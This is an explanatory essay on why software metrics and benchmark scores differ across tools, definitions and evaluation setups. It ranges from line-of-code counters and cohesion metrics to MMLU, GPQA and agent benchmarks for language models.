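Good evidence supports Aivosto's argument that strongly correlated variants of a metric are interchangeable. *Do Internal Software Metrics Have Relationship with Fault-proneness and Change-proneness?* (2023) reports that how often a system's code changes had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of all lines, 0.46 with lines that contain source code and 0.50 with blank lines. The same counts' correlations with faults were 0.32, 0.32 and 0.33. A researcher asking whether larger systems change more often, or have more faults, would have reached the same conclusion with any of them. Only the number of comment lines had noticeably weaker correlations, at 0.25 for changes and 0.12 for faults.

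Even metrics with different names can be close substitutes. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) compares cyclomatic complexity with the number of executable lines in one software library. The number of lines was about 3.96 times the complexity, or about one decision for every four lines. This ratio accounted for about 93% of the variation, though the fit may look somewhat better than it is because the analysis forces the fitted line through zero. If complexity and length are almost interchangeable, two ways of counting complexity should usually give similar results too.

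For cohesion, however, the choice of metric can change the conclusion. In one data set in *A Comparative Study of Different Source Code Metrics and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), the original metric for lack of cohesion correlates strongly with a later variant, LCOM3, and with physical lines of code, but only weakly with logical lines. Whether larger classes appear less cohesive therefore depends on how one counts lines. *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) warns that cohesion values can be compared only if they come from the same definition.

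Two tools' measurements can correlate perfectly and still lead to different decisions. If one tool always counts twice as many lines as another, the correlation is 1, but a team that reviews every file above 250 lines may review far more files with the first tool.

An imperfect correlation can also hide changes in ranking. Most projects have many small files and a few very large ones, and any sensible count will separate the two groups, which raises the correlation. Programmers usually care about the order of the large files, where the differences are smaller relative to the counting errors. That is how Designite and Structure101 could have a correlation of 0.95 for size and still disagree, on average, about four of the 20 largest files.

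The correlation argument works for studying a general relationship across many files or systems, but it's much weaker for listing the worst files or enforcing a limit.

### Tools that study a project's history

Researchers also use metrics to study how people work together on software, drawing on repositories that record every change to a project in saved sets called "commits". Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Tool Matter?*, compared two tools for analysing these records, Codeface and Kaiaulu, on ten open-source projects. Kaiaulu's design is partly based on Codeface's, and the groups behind them had worked together before, so one might expect the tools' results to agree closely.

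The tools showed similar general trends, but their counts of commits and developers differed by up to 500%. In one period of the data-processing project Spark, Codeface counted 1,593 commits and Kaiaulu 331. The main cause was a Kaiaulu setting that limits the analysis to file types the user lists. The configurations from earlier studies left out Scala, Spark's main language, so Kaiaulu missed two of the most active developers in one period.

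Other gaps came from differing definitions. Both tools measure how closely two developers collaborate by adding up the lines they contribute to the same functions. Suppose Ana has changed a function in three earlier commits, five lines of each remain, and Ben now adds ten lines. Codeface adds Ben's ten lines to Ana's five for each earlier commit, which gives 3 × (10 + 5) = 45. Kaiaulu counts Ben's lines only once and gets 10 + 15 = 25. This resembles the choice between unique calls and all calls in fan-out, and neither answer is obviously wrong. This difference, together with others between the tools, gave the strongest collaboration in the emulator project QEMU a value of 261,362 in Codeface and 11,960 in Kaiaulu.

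Hoess and colleagues then tried to make Kaiaulu reproduce Codeface's results. They matched the file filters, changed how Kaiaulu recognised the same person under different names, and wrote new code, which took more than ten rounds of analysis of about a week each. Afterwards, the median share of files and developers that both tools found was above 90% in every project. The collaboration scores did not converge in the same way. When Kaiaulu used Codeface's formula, its highest score for QEMU rose to 10,429,560, about 40 times Codeface's, because its input data also included developers' repeated edits to their own test files.

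None of this shows that a published conclusion would change. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one would by repeating the central analyses of three influential studies with four tools: Codeface, Kaiaulu, git2net and GrimoireLab. It kept the statistical analysis the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the tools.

One of the studies, by Gote and colleagues (2022), had found that developers are less productive in larger teams, which fits Brooks' law that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The finding held with all four tools on a sample of ten projects. The correlation between team size and commits per developer was always negative and varied by at most 0.04. But a secondary result, the relationship between productivity and the average number of incoming links in the network of collaborators, was positive with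 three tools and negative with GrimoireLab. The links in GrimoireLab's networks have no direction, so the researchers had to substitute the total number of links, which is a different metric.

Another study's conclusion did change with the tool used. Foucault and colleagues (2015) had concluded that software quality suffers when outsiders frequently join a project. In the repeat, a tool's results supported this conclusion if the 95% interval for the correlation between newcomers' activity and bugs was entirely above zero in at least three of five projects. Codeface's results met this threshold with three projects, but the other tools' results did not, with two each.

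The reversal was narrow, though. All four tools gave positive intervals for AngularJS and Rails, and none did for jQuery or Ansible, so the outcome depended on Jenkins. Its interval ran from 0.02 to 0.55 with Codeface and from −0.03 to 0.55 with git2net. These results are almost the same, and only a strict cut-off at zero put them on opposite sides. Switching tools revealed that the evidence was fragile from the start. The original data had given positive intervals for four of the five projects, which must have looked much more solid.

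Switching tools can produce a much clearer reversal. GrimoireLab counts commits from all branches, the parallel versions of a project, while the other three tools count only those on the branch the user selects. For the database PostgreSQL, GrimoireLab showed activity peaking in the most recent periods, whereas the other tools showed an overall decline. A company checking whether the project was still healthy could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the tool.

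### Which metrics survive a change of tool?

The safest metrics count things that the programming language clearly marks. All five tools found 47 classes in SimMetrics. The number of children should be nearly as safe, and it did well in the 2008 experiment, but its average for SimMetrics ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 across tools. If each average covers all 47 classes, the tools found between about 25 and 35 children.

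The tools agree much more on how files rank by line count than on the counts themselves, which is enough for some purposes. Lefever and colleagues compared file size with the number of times a file changes, and each of their four size counts had a correlation of at least 0.5 with changes in seven of the ten projects. All four tools therefore support the claim that larger files tend to change more often, even though one of them counted more lines in a file than it contains.

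Cyclomatic complexity passes the same test. Designite's and Succinct Code Counter's versions also each reached 0.5 in seven projects, but this seems to be largely because complex files are long. After Lefever and colleagues divided by length, neither version reached 0.5 in any project. A team looking for files that are complex for their length can't rely on the two tools to pick the same ones.

Measures of coupling, cohesion and collaboration are the least reliable, because they depend on how each tool defines a connection. The third study that Hoess and colleagues repeated used one such measure. In it, Joblin and colleagues (2017) sorted developers into a core group and occasional contributors, by either simple counts or position in the network of collaborators, and concluded that the two approaches broadly agree. The conclusion held with all four tools, with better-than-chance agreement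 in 88% to 94% of comparisons.

Yet the tools often disagreed about who the core developers were. When the researchers sorted people by number of commits, pairs of tools reached substantial agreement in 68% of the periods compared. By lines of code, the figure was 59%, and with the network measures it was at most 13%. Small samples don't explain the low agreement on the network measures, because it was only 3% or 4% in periods with at least 60 developers. A researcher could confirm the general claim with any of the tools, but a manager who used the network measures to decide whom to ask about a bug would often get different names after switching tools.

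## What has software engineering done to make measurements comparable?

A shared written definition does not always make two tools' measurements agree. Two teams on an air-traffic project at Eurocontrol, which coordinates flights across Europe, wrote a joint document defining their metrics but still got different results. They resolved most of the issues only after formally mapping the modelling language, the notation for the software's design, to the metrics.

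Even a carefully worded document can leave a metric ambiguous. "Count the methods of each class" doesn't specify whether to include methods that a class inherits from another class, or methods that have a name but no code yet. Two programmers can implement it differently without noticing that they have made a choice. Writing a formal mapping requires going through the notation element by element, so these questions come up before anyone measures anything.

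### Checklists for counting lines

Park wanted people who count lines of code to decide in advance which lines to count. To show why, he gave several audiences a C program that prints a temperature table and asked how many physical lines it had. It has nine, not counting a blank one. Leaving out the two lines that contain only a brace gives seven, and also leaving out the three that name constants gives four. The answers varied widely, even though one audience was a users' group for COCOMO, a model that estimates a project's cost from its size, and its members presumably shared a definition of size.

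Park's remedy was a checklist of the attributes of a line of code that might matter to someone, such as what type of statement it contains, who or what produced it, whether it is new, and whether the customer receives it. The checklist gives the possible values for each attribute, and the person defining the count marks each value as included or excluded. The values must not overlap. Otherwise some lines would count twice, and it would be unclear whether to count a line that fits both an included and an excluded value.

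A line that contains more than one type of statement counts only as the type with the highest precedence. Executable code ranks first, followed by declarations, compiler directives and comments. Under this rule, the two lines of the `price` function that SonarQube counts as both code and comments would count only as code.

Logical statements take more work to define, because each language marks the start and end of a statement differently. Park warned that a rule like "count terminal semicolons" leaves each organisation to decide what "terminal" means. His audiences couldn't agree on how many statements there are in `if A then B else C endif;`. He provided extra forms for recording the counting rules, one for each language, but advised organisations to start with physical lines and add logical statements only after they had written down these rules.

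The checklist makes a definition clear without choosing one. Park said that his report was not a standard and that there was no universally best way to fill in the form. Two companies can therefore both follow the checklist and count different things. Readers will find out only if the companies attach their completed checklists to their figures, which is the last step of Park's procedure.

Many seem to have skipped that step. SCEA/ISPA's *A Standard Process for Software Code Counting* (2012), a talk at a conference of cost estimators, complained that every code counter supposedly followed Park's definitions but applied them in its own way. In its data from 2006, contractors' counts of C and C++ code were up to about 40% above or below those of a common counter. Vaughan and Caccavo (2008), of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, had made a similar complaint in *Counting Software Size*,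 saying that counting standards existed but that "the message isn't out" or people weren't following them consistently.

They illustrated the consequences with an invented example. Contractor A has written 500,000 lines in 2,500 person-months, and Contractor B has written 312,500 in the same time, so A seems to produce 200 lines per person-month and B 125. At these rates, if the next project needs 600,000 lines and a person-month costs $20,000, A's work would cost $60 million and B's $96 million.

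But A counted physical lines and B counted logical statements. Vaughan and Caccavo show sample output from a real counter in which the same files had 1.58 times as many physical lines as logical statements. The two contractors' figures differ by a factor of 1.6, so they may well have written the same amount of code. If the 600,000 lines are physical, they correspond to 375,000 of B's statements, and B would also need $60 million.

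### One counter for everyone

The common counter in both talks came from the University of Southern California (USC), which distributes it for free. It was first called CodeCount and is now the Unified Code Counter. A shared program goes further than a checklist because the choices about what to count are built in and applied automatically. USC also published the rules behind the program. *A SLOC Counting Standard* (2007), where SLOC stands for "source lines of code", reports that counts remained inconsistent in industry and research even after Park's institute and the engineering association IEEE had published definitions.

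*Improving Software Cost Estimates Using the Univariate Model* (Opaska, 2010) cites figures from that standard showing that the tools disagreed mostly about logical statements. Their physical counts were consistent, but for the same code, CodeCount's logical counts were about 2.5 times those of RSM and 2.1 times those of LocMetrics. This supports Park's advice to start with physical lines.

US government agencies adopted the counter slowly. SCEA/ISPA traces the effort to the mid-to-late 1990s, when cost analysts at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, saw that they needed consistent counts. A consulting firm suggested USC's counter in 2002 and spent the next few years extending it to more languages. By 2008 the office was using it in a joint working group with another intelligence agency.

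The Department of Defense then made the counter compulsory. A briefing from PSM (2016), a software measurement group, lists it among the new requirements for contractors' reports on software size and effort. CADE's *Unified Code Counter*, a page from the department's cost-data office, says that contractors must use the latest government-approved version, or USC's public version if they can't access it. The government also had the program independently checked. A Department of Defense instruction from October 2024 still requires the reports.

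This is better evidence of uptake than exists for most measurement standards, but there is less evidence that the tool has made counts more consistent. Two contractors who run the same version on the same files will get the same count, so the counter should remove the kind of disagreement that produced the 40% spread. However, CADE does not support its statement that the tool gives standardised results with a comparison of counts before and after the requirement.

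Using the same line counter also doesn't settle which files to count. Opaska describes a project with 20,000 physical lines, of which 5,000 came from a commercial product and 5,000 from free software. The programmers worked 10,000 hours. That is half an hour per line if the count includes everything, but an hour per line if it includes only the lines they wrote, which doubles an estimate for the next project. The same version of the same tool could produce both figures. Lincke, Lundberg and Löwe found this problem of scope in their 2008 experiment. Solving it requires a rule about which files to include as well as a shared program.

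### Numbered names for variants

Engineers can also keep all the variants and give each its own name. The best-known example is lack of cohesion (LCOM).

Suppose a class has four methods and three pieces of data. Two methods use only the first piece, another uses only the second, and the last uses only the third. Of the six pairs of methods, one shares data and five don't.

- LCOM1 is the number of pairs that share nothing, which is 5.
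- LCOM2 subtracts the pairs that do share something, with a minimum of zero, which gives 5 − 1 = 4.
- Another variant counts the separate groups of connected methods, of which there are 3.
- A fourth, by Brian Henderson-Sellers, is (m − a)/(m − 1), where m is the number of methods and a is the average number of methods that use each piece of data. Here a is 4/3, so the result is about 0.89.

When variants of a metric have separate names, readers can tell why one tool reports 5 and another reports 0.89. Separate names also let researchers test the variants against one another, and they are easy to introduce.

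The numbering became ambiguous too. Some researchers use "LCOM3" for the number of connected groups and "LCOM5" for Henderson-Sellers' formula, while others call that formula "LCOM3". The class above therefore has an LCOM3 of either 3 or 0.89. The labels for versions of cyclomatic complexity are ambiguous in the same way. A label is unambiguous only if everyone uses the same list of definitions, and nobody maintains an official list for LCOM.

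### Definitions that a computer can run

Goulão and Brito e Abreu grade metric definitions on a scale from "wish list" through informal and semi-formal to formal. Their example of a wish-list entry is a metric that "should provide an estimate of the complexity of interfaces", with no method for calculating it. A semi-formal definition has a formula but describes its inputs in ordinary language, like the one for component services discussed earlier. A formal definition also specifies the inputs using a metamodel, a precise description of the kinds of things a program can contain and how they connect.

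Fan-out shows what this adds. Suppose the metamodel says that a function contains calls and that each call has exactly one target function. Let C be the set of calls in a function and t(c) the target of call c. Then the two readings of fan-out are

all calls = |C|

unique functions = |{t(c) : c ∈ C}|

where the bars mean "the number of elements in". For `price`, C has four elements, but the set of targets contains only `add_fee` and `look_up`, so the results are 4 and 2. Nobody can write either formula without deciding which of the two they mean. If the metamodel also marks library functions, leaving them out takes one more condition, and a reader can see whether it is there. Engineers can write such formulas in a query language and run them directly on a model of the code, so that the definition and the tool become the same thing.

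The Object Management Group, the industry consortium behind the modelling language UML, has published metamodels for existing software and for metrics. ISO/IEC 5055, a 2021 international standard that grew out of related work, scores a program's reliability, security, performance efficiency and maintainability by counting specific weaknesses in the source code. It describes each weakness as a pattern that a tool can search for, so toolmakers don't have to decide for themselves what counts as a security flaw, for example.

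Few people can read formal definitions. Goulão and Brito e Abreu consider this the main shortcoming of such definitions, because practitioners often lack the mathematics. Users may also find it harder to notice a bad choice in a formal definition they can't check than in one written in plain language.

The other is that a tool still has to find the things it counts. Many weaknesses depend on what a program does when it runs, and no analyser can work that out for every program, so two tools searching for the same pattern can report different counts. Counts can differ even for structures with a textbook definition. Lefever and colleagues compared how three tools detect cycles, in which packages of code depend on one another. DV8 looks for pairs of packages that depend on each other, while the other two tools look for groups in which every package can reach every other. For the project NiFi,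 the tools found 41, 157 and 164 packages in cycles, so even the two tools that share a definition produced different counts.

### Manuals and exams for human counters

Function points measure how much a program does for its users, regardless of how many lines of code it takes. The person counting uses a description of the system to list its inputs, outputs, queries and data stores, then assigns each item points based on its type and difficulty. An input, for example, is worth 3, 4 or 6 points.

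Counting function points leaves a lot to judgement. If a screen lets a clerk both add and change an address, one counter may record a single input of average difficulty, worth 4 points, and another may record two simple inputs, worth 6 in total. The International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG) tries to control this variation with a manual of counting rules and examples, and it certifies counters who pass an exam.

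The method produces fairly similar counts. In a field experiment that Chris Kemerer published in 1993, pairs of counters who applied the standard rules to the same systems differed by a little over a tenth on average. That is less than the 40% either way for contractors' line counts, even though counting lines is mechanical. A detailed manual seems to have made human judgements more consistent than a general framework made counts by software. But a difference of a tenth is still too large if a contract pays by the function point and each side hires its own counter.

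The Department of Defense adopted this remedy too. The PSM briefing that lists the shared line counter also calls for IFPUG's rules in any report that uses function points.

Estimators also use function points to compare programs in different languages, but the published conversion rates differ. Opaska prints three published tables of how many lines of code one function point takes. They give 107, 73 and 175 lines for COBOL, an older business language, and 53, 60 and 80 for Java. So 5,000 lines of COBOL are equivalent to about 2,500 lines of Java by the first table and about 4,100 by the second. A project's apparent productivity can therefore change by more than half depending on the table, however carefully someone counted the lines.

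### Run rules, disclosure and audits

Makers of computers and databases have more reason than most programmers to distort measurements, because good benchmark scores help sell their products. In the 1980s, database vendors advertised results on DebitCredit, a test that imitates a bank's cash transactions. Several ran their own versions that left out expensive parts, such as the network of bank terminals, so buyers couldn't compare the results even though they were all in transactions per second.

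Vendors responded in 1988 by founding the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its specifications define what a system must do during a test and how to calculate the system's price, and a vendor has to publish a report with enough detail for someone else to repeat the run. An auditor certified by the council checks the result before publication, and competitors can challenge it afterwards. The council also polices advertising. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertisements that claimed a better result than IBM's before Oracle had submitted one.

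The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), founded in the same year, does something similar for processors. Vendors could tune the settings of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, separately for every test program, so SPEC's run rules cover those settings and define two scores. The "base" score requires the same settings for all test programs in a given language, while the "peak" score allows individual tuning. This again gives different measurements separate names, but here SPEC decides what each name means.

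SPEC also fixed the aggregation rule. For each test program, it divides the time on a reference machine by the time on the tested machine, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. With an ordinary average, the choice of reference machine could change the ranking. Suppose machine X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine Y runs them in 20 and 25. An ordinary average of the ratios ranks Y first if X is the reference machine, but ranks X first if Y is the reference machine. The geometric mean ranks X first in both cases.

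| Reference machine's times | Ordinary average: X | Ordinary average: Y | Geometric mean: X | Geometric mean: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 seconds | 6.25 | 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 20 and 400 seconds | 6 | 8.5 | 4.47 | 4.00 |

By the ordinary average, X scores higher than Y with the first reference machine and lower with the second. By the geometric mean, X scores about 12% higher whichever reference machine is used, because the reference times cancel in the ratio of the two scores.

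People have an incentive to look for gaps in rules like these, so enforcement matters. In early 2024, SPEC disqualified more than 2,600 published processor results because Intel's compiler included an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one of the test programs. SPEC could identify every affected result, rather than just warn readers to be careful, because the vendors had disclosed which compiler they used.

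Audits are expensive, which limits how many results vendors submit. They also can't make a benchmark relevant. Even a carefully audited score on a simulated bank's workload may be a poor guide for a hospital buying a database.

### Naming the tool

Researchers who compare software have no auditors, so they often rely on reporting the tool along with the number. *Measuring Woody*, a study of the size of the Debian operating system, goes further and defines a line of code as whatever the program SLOCCount identifies as one. This definition satisfies Park's test of repeatability, even though it sounds circular. Anyone with the same program and the same files can get the same count, including in odd cases that a written definition would have missed.

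When researchers don't state their rule for counting code, others have to guess it. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) tried to repeat three earlier studies, one of which had excluded "unessential" code without defining the term. The replication counted every non-empty line instead. If its result had differed from the earlier study's, nobody could have said whether open-source growth had changed or the counting rule was responsible.

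Few researchers seem to explain how they count lines of code. *The Wonderful Wizard of LoC* (Alpernas, Feldman and Peleg, 2020) surveyed recent papers that had won awards at eight leading computing conferences. It found that 44% made claims about code size, mostly in lines, but only one explained how it counted them. In a very small sample of the programs behind the papers, blank lines, comments and the like made up to 16% of the reported length.

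Comments and blank lines can make up a larger share of the count. Alpernas and colleagues mention Tinisat, a program that solves logic problems, which its author first described as having under 800 lines and later under 550 without comments and blanks. The researchers advise using a standard tool such as cloc and reporting sizes only in comparisons that use the same method for everything.

Naming a standard tool may not be enough to make measurements comparable unless its counting rules are also known. *PyReprism* (2026) introduces a new code analyser and compares its comment counts with cloc's on 1,440 files. The counts match exactly on 78% of the files. The match rate is low for Python and Bash because the tools follow different rules on, for example, whether a blank line inside a long comment counts as blank. Researchers could explain the mismatch because they could look up what both tools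 do.

### Correcting for the tool

If two tools differ in a known way, one tool's numbers should be convertible into the other's. *PyReprism* does this for cyclomatic complexity. An existing tool, Lizard, starts each function's score at 1, and these starting values make up 62% of the total in a typical Java file. The paper's new tool counts only decisions. Once the researchers left out Lizard's starting values, the correlation between the two tools, adjusted for file size, was 0.94 for Java and ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for other languages. But the two tools' scores for the same file were within two points of each other in just 60% to 98% of files, depending on the language. The correction made the tools agree fairly well on ranking, but a team that enforces a complexity limit still couldn't switch between them.

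Often only the company that sells a tool knows its counting rules. Staron, Durisic and Rana, in *Improving Measurement Certainty by Using Calibration to Find Systematic Measurement Error*, therefore borrowed calibration from physics, where a laboratory checks a scale by weighing an object of known mass. They wrote a C++ program with exactly 10 lines of code and ran four line counters on it. Two tools counted 10, one counted 9, and a tool called Understand counted 8. They then used the four tools to measure five large open-source programs, and raised Understand's results by 20% and those of the tool that had counted 9 by 10%.

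The table shows how much higher the highest of the four counts was than the lowest, calculated from their data before and after this correction.

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 23% | 9% |
| Firefox | 27% | 8% |
| Open Office | 18% | 10% |
| Android | 1% | 20% |
| Chrome | 40% | 17% |

The correction brought the tools closer together on four programs but drove them apart on Android, where they had almost agreed. Understand's shortfall is evidently not a fixed percentage. Staron and colleagues note that the tool doesn't count curly brackets, so its shortfall should depend on how often programmers put a bracket on its own line. A 10-line program can't represent the style of millions of lines written by thousands of people. (Raising 8 by 20% also gives only 9.6. A correction to 10 would need 25%, which would have made the result for Android even worse.)

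It is also hard to judge whether the correction worked, because nobody knows the true size of these programs under the intended definition. The researchers used the median of the four tools' counts as a substitute. Measured against that median, the error of USC's counter rose on four of the five programs even though its own counts hadn't changed, because increases in two other tools' counts had moved the median.

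Treating a difference between tools as measurement error makes sense if they are designed to measure the same thing and one is slightly off. But if one tool is designed to count brackets and another to exclude them, neither is in error, and the gap between their results will depend on the code. Correcting for that gap requires running both tools on a sample of the programs in question.

### Why some remedies held

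The shared counter and the benchmark audits changed what people reported because someone had the power to reject a number. Department of Defense contractors have to file their reports in the required form. A computer maker can't publish an official SPEC or TPC score without following the rules, and its competitors have an incentive to check. Researchers face no such pressure when they publish papers, and the conferences in Alpernas and colleagues' survey gave prizes to papers with unexplained line counts.

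Buyers needed a clear rule as well as power, because they can't enforce a rule that two honest people read differently. Park's checklist was available to defence buyers in 1992, but contractors using it could choose what to count and build their own tools to count it. The department got a common rule when it required a particular counting program. For measurements that need human judgement, a detailed manual and an exam came closest to providing a common rule.

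Access to the original material also matters. SPEC could withdraw results years later because it had kept the details of each run, and the researchers who studied Debian could tell others exactly how to repeat their count. A total published without the code, tool or settings behind it can't be converted to another definition, even if everyone later agrees on what the definition should have been.

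## Can one AI benchmark give different scores for the same model?

In 2023, people who followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there on a test called MMLU than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard, explains why.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Three groups had written code to run it: the Berkeley team that created the test, Stanford researchers who included it in a collection of benchmarks called HELM, and the non-profit EleutherAI, which included it in its own evaluation harness. Meta had adapted the Berkeley code, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's.

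The three prompts were almost the same, and all gave the model five solved examples first. EleutherAI's prompt left out the opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices" before the answers, and the Berkeley prompt left out the word "Question" before the question. The more important difference was how the code determined which answer the model had chosen.

### Three ways to mark the same answer

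Given a text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An evaluator can turn these probabilities into an answer in several ways.

- **Compare four letters.** The Berkeley code looks only at the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer.
- **Generate a letter.** HELM takes whatever token the model finds most probable and marks it correct only if it is the right letter.
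- **Compare whole answers.** EleutherAI's code calculated the probability of each full answer, meaning the letter and the text after it, and took the highest.

These rules can give different results for the same question. Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 40% to the word "The", 25% to A, 15% to B, 12% to C and 8% to D. Comparing only the four letters gives A, which is right. Generating the most likely token gives "The", which is wrong, even though the model gave A a higher probability than the other letters.

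The code compares whole answers by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each one. If the text after "A" has a probability of 0.3 and the text after "B" has 0.8, answer A gets 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 and answer B gets 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The code therefore picks B, the wrong answer. This method puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. An evaluator can correct for this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities and dividing by the number of tokens. If answer A has 10 tokens and answer B has 5, A scores −2.59/10 = −0.26 and B scores −2.12/5 = −0.42, so the code picks A again.

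Hugging Face ran all three versions of the code on eight models. The scores are the share of questions each model got right.

| Model | Compare four letters (Berkeley) | Generate a letter (HELM) | Compare whole answers (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
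| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 percentage points lower on MMLU with EleutherAI's evaluation code than with Berkeley's. Random variation can't explain a gap that size, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which puts the standard error below half a point.

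The Berkeley and HELM scores mostly agree within a point or two, so letting the model write something other than a letter made little difference for these models. Comparing whole answers changed the scores much more, and unevenly across models. Falcon-40B lost only 3 points relative to the Berkeley code, while Falcon-7B gained almost 10. Falcon-40B therefore rose from third place to first, so someone who wanted the best free model would have picked it from the leaderboard but LLaMA-65B from either of the other columns.

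The order also changed among the lower-ranked models. LLaMA-7B clearly beat the three models below it under the Berkeley code, and those three scored barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Under EleutherAI's code, all four were within two points of each other and Falcon-7B was slightly ahead, so no constant correction would convert one column of scores into another.

Hugging Face considered choosing the procedure with the highest average score, because it brings out the most ability, and said that this was the Berkeley code. In Hugging Face's own table, though, HELM's average is slightly higher, at 0.426 against 0.423. Limiting a model to four letters also hints at how to answer, which may help weak models too much. The method needs the token probabilities as well, and companies that sell access to their models don't always reveal these.

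While Hugging Face was still writing its post, volunteers around EleutherAI rewrote the harness's MMLU code to work like Berkeley's and reproduce its scores, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model on the leaderboard. This removed the discrepancy with Meta's paper. However, "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" could now refer to a score from either the old or the new code, so a reader who finds such a score needs to know which version produced it.

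### What developers reported

A year later, developers' MMLU scores were closer to independent results, but still too far off to rank similar models. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang compared 25 published scores with their own results from a single setup. The largest gap was 5 points.

All eight models that users could reach only through a company's service, such as GPT-4 and the Claude models, scored lower in the independent test than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 models that anyone could download scored 0.5 points higher on average. Anthropic had reported 78.5% for Claude 2.1, one point above the 77.5% Alibaba reported for Qwen1.5 (72B). In the independent test, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% and trailed the Alibaba model by about 4 points.

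This could mean that companies tuned their prompts to raise their own models' scores, but Mai and Liang also describe problems in their own testing. Anthropic's service rejected their standard prompt for Claude 2, so they had to change the format. Claude 3 answered in full sentences when the test required a letter, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Some developers had also tested internal versions of a model that outsiders couldn't use.

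In one prominent comparison, the prompting method changed which model came out ahead. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 had seen five solved examples and answered directly, while Gemini Ultra had reasoned in writing first, with an extra rule for handling uncertain answers. When Gemini Ultra was tested with GPT-4's method, it scored 83.7%.

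A score may be ambiguous even when a report names both the benchmark and the code used to run it. HELM MMLU covers all 57 subjects, while HELM Lite, another leaderboard from the same group, reports MMLU scores based on only five.

### Multiple-choice tests today

Prompts matter less for recent models, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, looked at four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Each program words the instructions differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1.

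When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so this is a difference of about 12 questions. For a score near the middle of that range, the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is about 6 points either way. This formula covers the luck of which questions are in the test, however, and all the settings used the same questions. The more direct evidence is that scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything. The different prompts may have had some effect, but the test is too small to reveal it.

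Epoch AI also found that developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs. Developers can therefore each write their own version of a test and still get comparable results. One likely reason is that current models reason at length and then answer in the requested format, so the evaluator has less to interpret than in 2023.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, many companies run copies of it and sell access. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several of these hosts, and the scores varied by host for every model it tested. Some hosts cut answers off before the model had finished, or turned away requests when they were too busy. When requests came through an intermediary, Amazon's service didn't receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed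 the same at all three levels.

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then counted them as wrong answers. It doesn't normally count them this way, so the experiment exaggerates the effect on its published scores. But an evaluator who doesn't check for such errors would be measuring the host's reliability along with the model's knowledge. New models, which people most want to compare, had more of these problems than established ones.

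### Why agent tasks leave more to the evaluator

To run a multiple-choice test, an evaluator has to choose a prompt, a few settings and a way to read the answer. Testing an agent requires more choices because it works through a task in many steps. The evaluator also has to decide which tools the agent gets, how much of the earlier steps stays in its memory, how long it can run and what kind of computer it works on.

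Small effects can also build up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks (0.98 to the power of 50). If a better tool raises that to 99%, the model will finish about 61%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which reduces this compounding effect, but multiple-choice questions don't have it at all.

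SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which an agent has to change a program's code until it passes certain tests. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the choice of scaffold affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark's setup, especially for weaker models.

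A model's score can even depend on the API used to send it requests. OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified improve by up to 3% with its newer API instead of the older one that most companies imitate. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between two such APIs on tau-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer. Another language model plays the customer, and the choice of that model can also change the score.

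Agent benchmarks are also hard to run in full. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 334 of those 477, it would score 70%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could solve. That range is much smaller than the effect of a scaffold but larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

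### The two setups of ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who played the same games.

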